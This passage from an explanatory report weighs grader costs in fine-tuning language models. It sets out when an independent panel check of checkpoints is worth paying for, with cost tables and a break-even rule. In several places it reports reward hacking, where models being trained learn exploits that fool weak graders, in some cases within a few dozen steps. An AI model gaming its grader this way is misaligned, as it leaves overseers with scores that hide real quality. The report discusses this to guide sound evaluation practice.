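Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs made five passes over 12,519 training prompts, with 16 answers per prompt on each pass, or about a million gradings. Their panel took 900 calls to score each model, or about 18,000 for the base model and 19 checkpoints. The table shows what the medical example and OpenAI's sample job would cost with GPT-6 models. It uses the token counts from OpenAI's log for the sample job, and 4,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens for each medical grading.

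| | OpenAI's sample job | Medical run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradings during training | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Training grader at Luna's price | $1 | $1,150 |
| Training grader at Sol's price | $19 | $23,000 |
| Training grader at Astra's price | $94 | $115,000 |
| Panel check at Astra's price | $59 for 6,300 calls | $2,070 for 18,000 calls |

In a job as small as OpenAI's, the customer can afford both the best grader and the check. In the medical run, moving from Luna's price to Sol's would add almost $22,000, more than ten times the cost of the panel. These prices don't show how accurately the GPT-6 models would mark the rubrics. The check also costs less relative to training as the trained model gets larger. Mahmoud and colleagues' 32B run used about five times as much processor time as the 7B run, but each checkpoint still needed the same 900 panel calls.

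A slower grader also lengthens training. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model may take ten times as long to grade an answer as a non-reasoning model. In the sample log, each grading took about 2.7 seconds. If all gradings in a step ran at once, a grader ten times slower would add 24 seconds per step, or about $13 over the job. But the service limits how many can run at once. If grading had taken up all 227 seconds that the log records for sampling, the slower grader would add 11 hours and about $1,135, far more than its tokens would cost.

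The stronger medical grader was worth using because it wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weaker one, and training with it produced a model that scored higher on HealthBench. But it still made errors, and a better grader can't fix gaps in the rubrics. Without a separate check, the customer would have no independent evidence that the more expensive grader had helped.

Price is a poor guide to accuracy among small graders, so it makes sense to compare several before training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, agreement with the panel ranged from 62% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 90% for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37% of criteria, compared with 5% for GPT-OSS-20B. Having a panel mark 300 answers would cost about $100 at Astra's price, and running the small graders would add very little. The comparison uses answers from the untrained model, so it can't show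 how accurately a grader will mark answers that use tricks the model learns later.

OpenAI advises customers to use the smallest grader that meets their quality requirements. Microsoft suggests GPT-4.1-nano for early experiments, GPT-4.1-mini once the rubric is stable, and GPT-4.1 for production or complex rubrics. Both approaches control costs, but Microsoft's uses the weakest grader in the earliest runs, before anyone knows whether the model can exploit it. For a large job, it is sensible to train a pilot run with the best cheap grader, then score the checkpoints with an independent grader. If the two graders' scores diverge, the customer can pay for a stronger training grader before the full run.

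### The break-even rule

The check pays when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that it changes which model the customer deploys, V is the average value of the quality saved when it does, and C is the cost of the check. If the independent grader sometimes replaces a good checkpoint with a worse one, those losses count against V. For a task in which each answer is right or wrong,

V = number of answers × reduction in the error rate × cost of a wrong answer

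In a low-stakes version of the questionnaire, Copernicus's staff use the model for 6,000 internal questions a year and read every answer. A wrong answer costs about $5 in correction time. Because the training grader is a weak judge, there is a 30% chance that the check would change the choice of checkpoint, and the change would reduce the error rate by 5 percentage points.

In the high-stakes version, the model answers 60,000 questions a year from clients, and each wrong answer costs an average of $50 in rework and lost business. The training grader is stronger, so the chance of a change is only 10%. Copernicus adds the 30 hours of expert ratings to the basic check and accepts a day's delay, which costs about $1,150.

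| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided if the choice changes | 300 | 3,000 |
| Value of avoiding them (V) | $1,500 | $150,000 |
| Chance of a change (p) | 30% | 10% |
| Expected value of the check | $450 | $15,000 |
| Cost of the check (C) | $2,463 | About $6,600 |
| Chance needed to break even | Impossible | 4.4% |

These stakes and chances are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values. In the low-stakes case, the check would cost more than it saved even if it were certain to change the choice. In the high-stakes case, the break-even chance is less than half the assumed one. The check costs more than Microsoft's $5,000 training limit, so a budget set at a small percentage of the training bill would rule it out, even though it is well worth running in the high-stakes case.

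The low-stakes case assumes a service that charges only for tokens. On a service that charges $1.70 per hour for hosting, one fine-tuned model would cost $14,892 a year to host. Reducing the error rate by 10 points would save only $3,000 a year in the low-stakes case, so the base model would be the better choice whichever checkpoint was selected. Customers should do this calculation before they pay for training or a check.

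Nobody can know p and V exactly before the first run, but the losses that Mahmoud, Yang and their colleagues measured help set a range. They ran from 0.3 points with a strong training grader to about 20 with a weak one. These are benchmark scores, so a point doesn't necessarily mean one more wrong answer per hundred. A customer who is unsure can calculate the break-even value of p, as in the table, and consider whether the real chance is likely to be higher.

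This calculation understates the value of the first check of a new grader, because the result also informs later runs. If the two scores stay close throughout the run, the customer can lower the estimate of p and spend less on checking next time. The estimate should rise again if the customer changes the grader or trains for longer, since in some models exploits appear only after hundreds of steps.

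### When a light check is enough

In the low-stakes case, Copernicus could test only the base model, a checkpoint from the middle of training and the last checkpoint. With 100 prompts and one judge at Sol's price, the answers and judge calls cost about $13. Two hours of setup and reading would bring the total to $213. A test this small mainly detects large failures. If it has a 10% chance of preventing a 10-point rise in the error rate, it is worth $300, which is more than it costs.

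A light check also suits tasks with an exact grader, such as arithmetic or data extraction, because the training score measures most of what the customer wants. The remaining risks are wrong reference answers, a faulty parser and requirements the grader leaves out. Running a separately written parser over the saved answers takes almost no compute, and a person can read 30 of the answers in an hour or two.

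Short runs give a model less time to learn an exploit, but in Wang's experiments a few dozen steps were enough to fool the weakest judges. A 20-step job may need only the light check if its judge is strong, but it needs closer attention if the judge is weak and untested.

The stakes are also low if someone reads every answer before it goes out, or if the customer can return to the base model within minutes, because a poor choice of checkpoint then does limited damage before anyone corrects it. But the reader must be able to recognise the errors, and a hurried reader could, like the training grader, miss a confident claim about encryption that the policy does not support.

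If the light check finds that the middle checkpoint beats the last one, or that neither beats the base model, the customer can pay for the full comparison, as long as all the checkpoints still exist.
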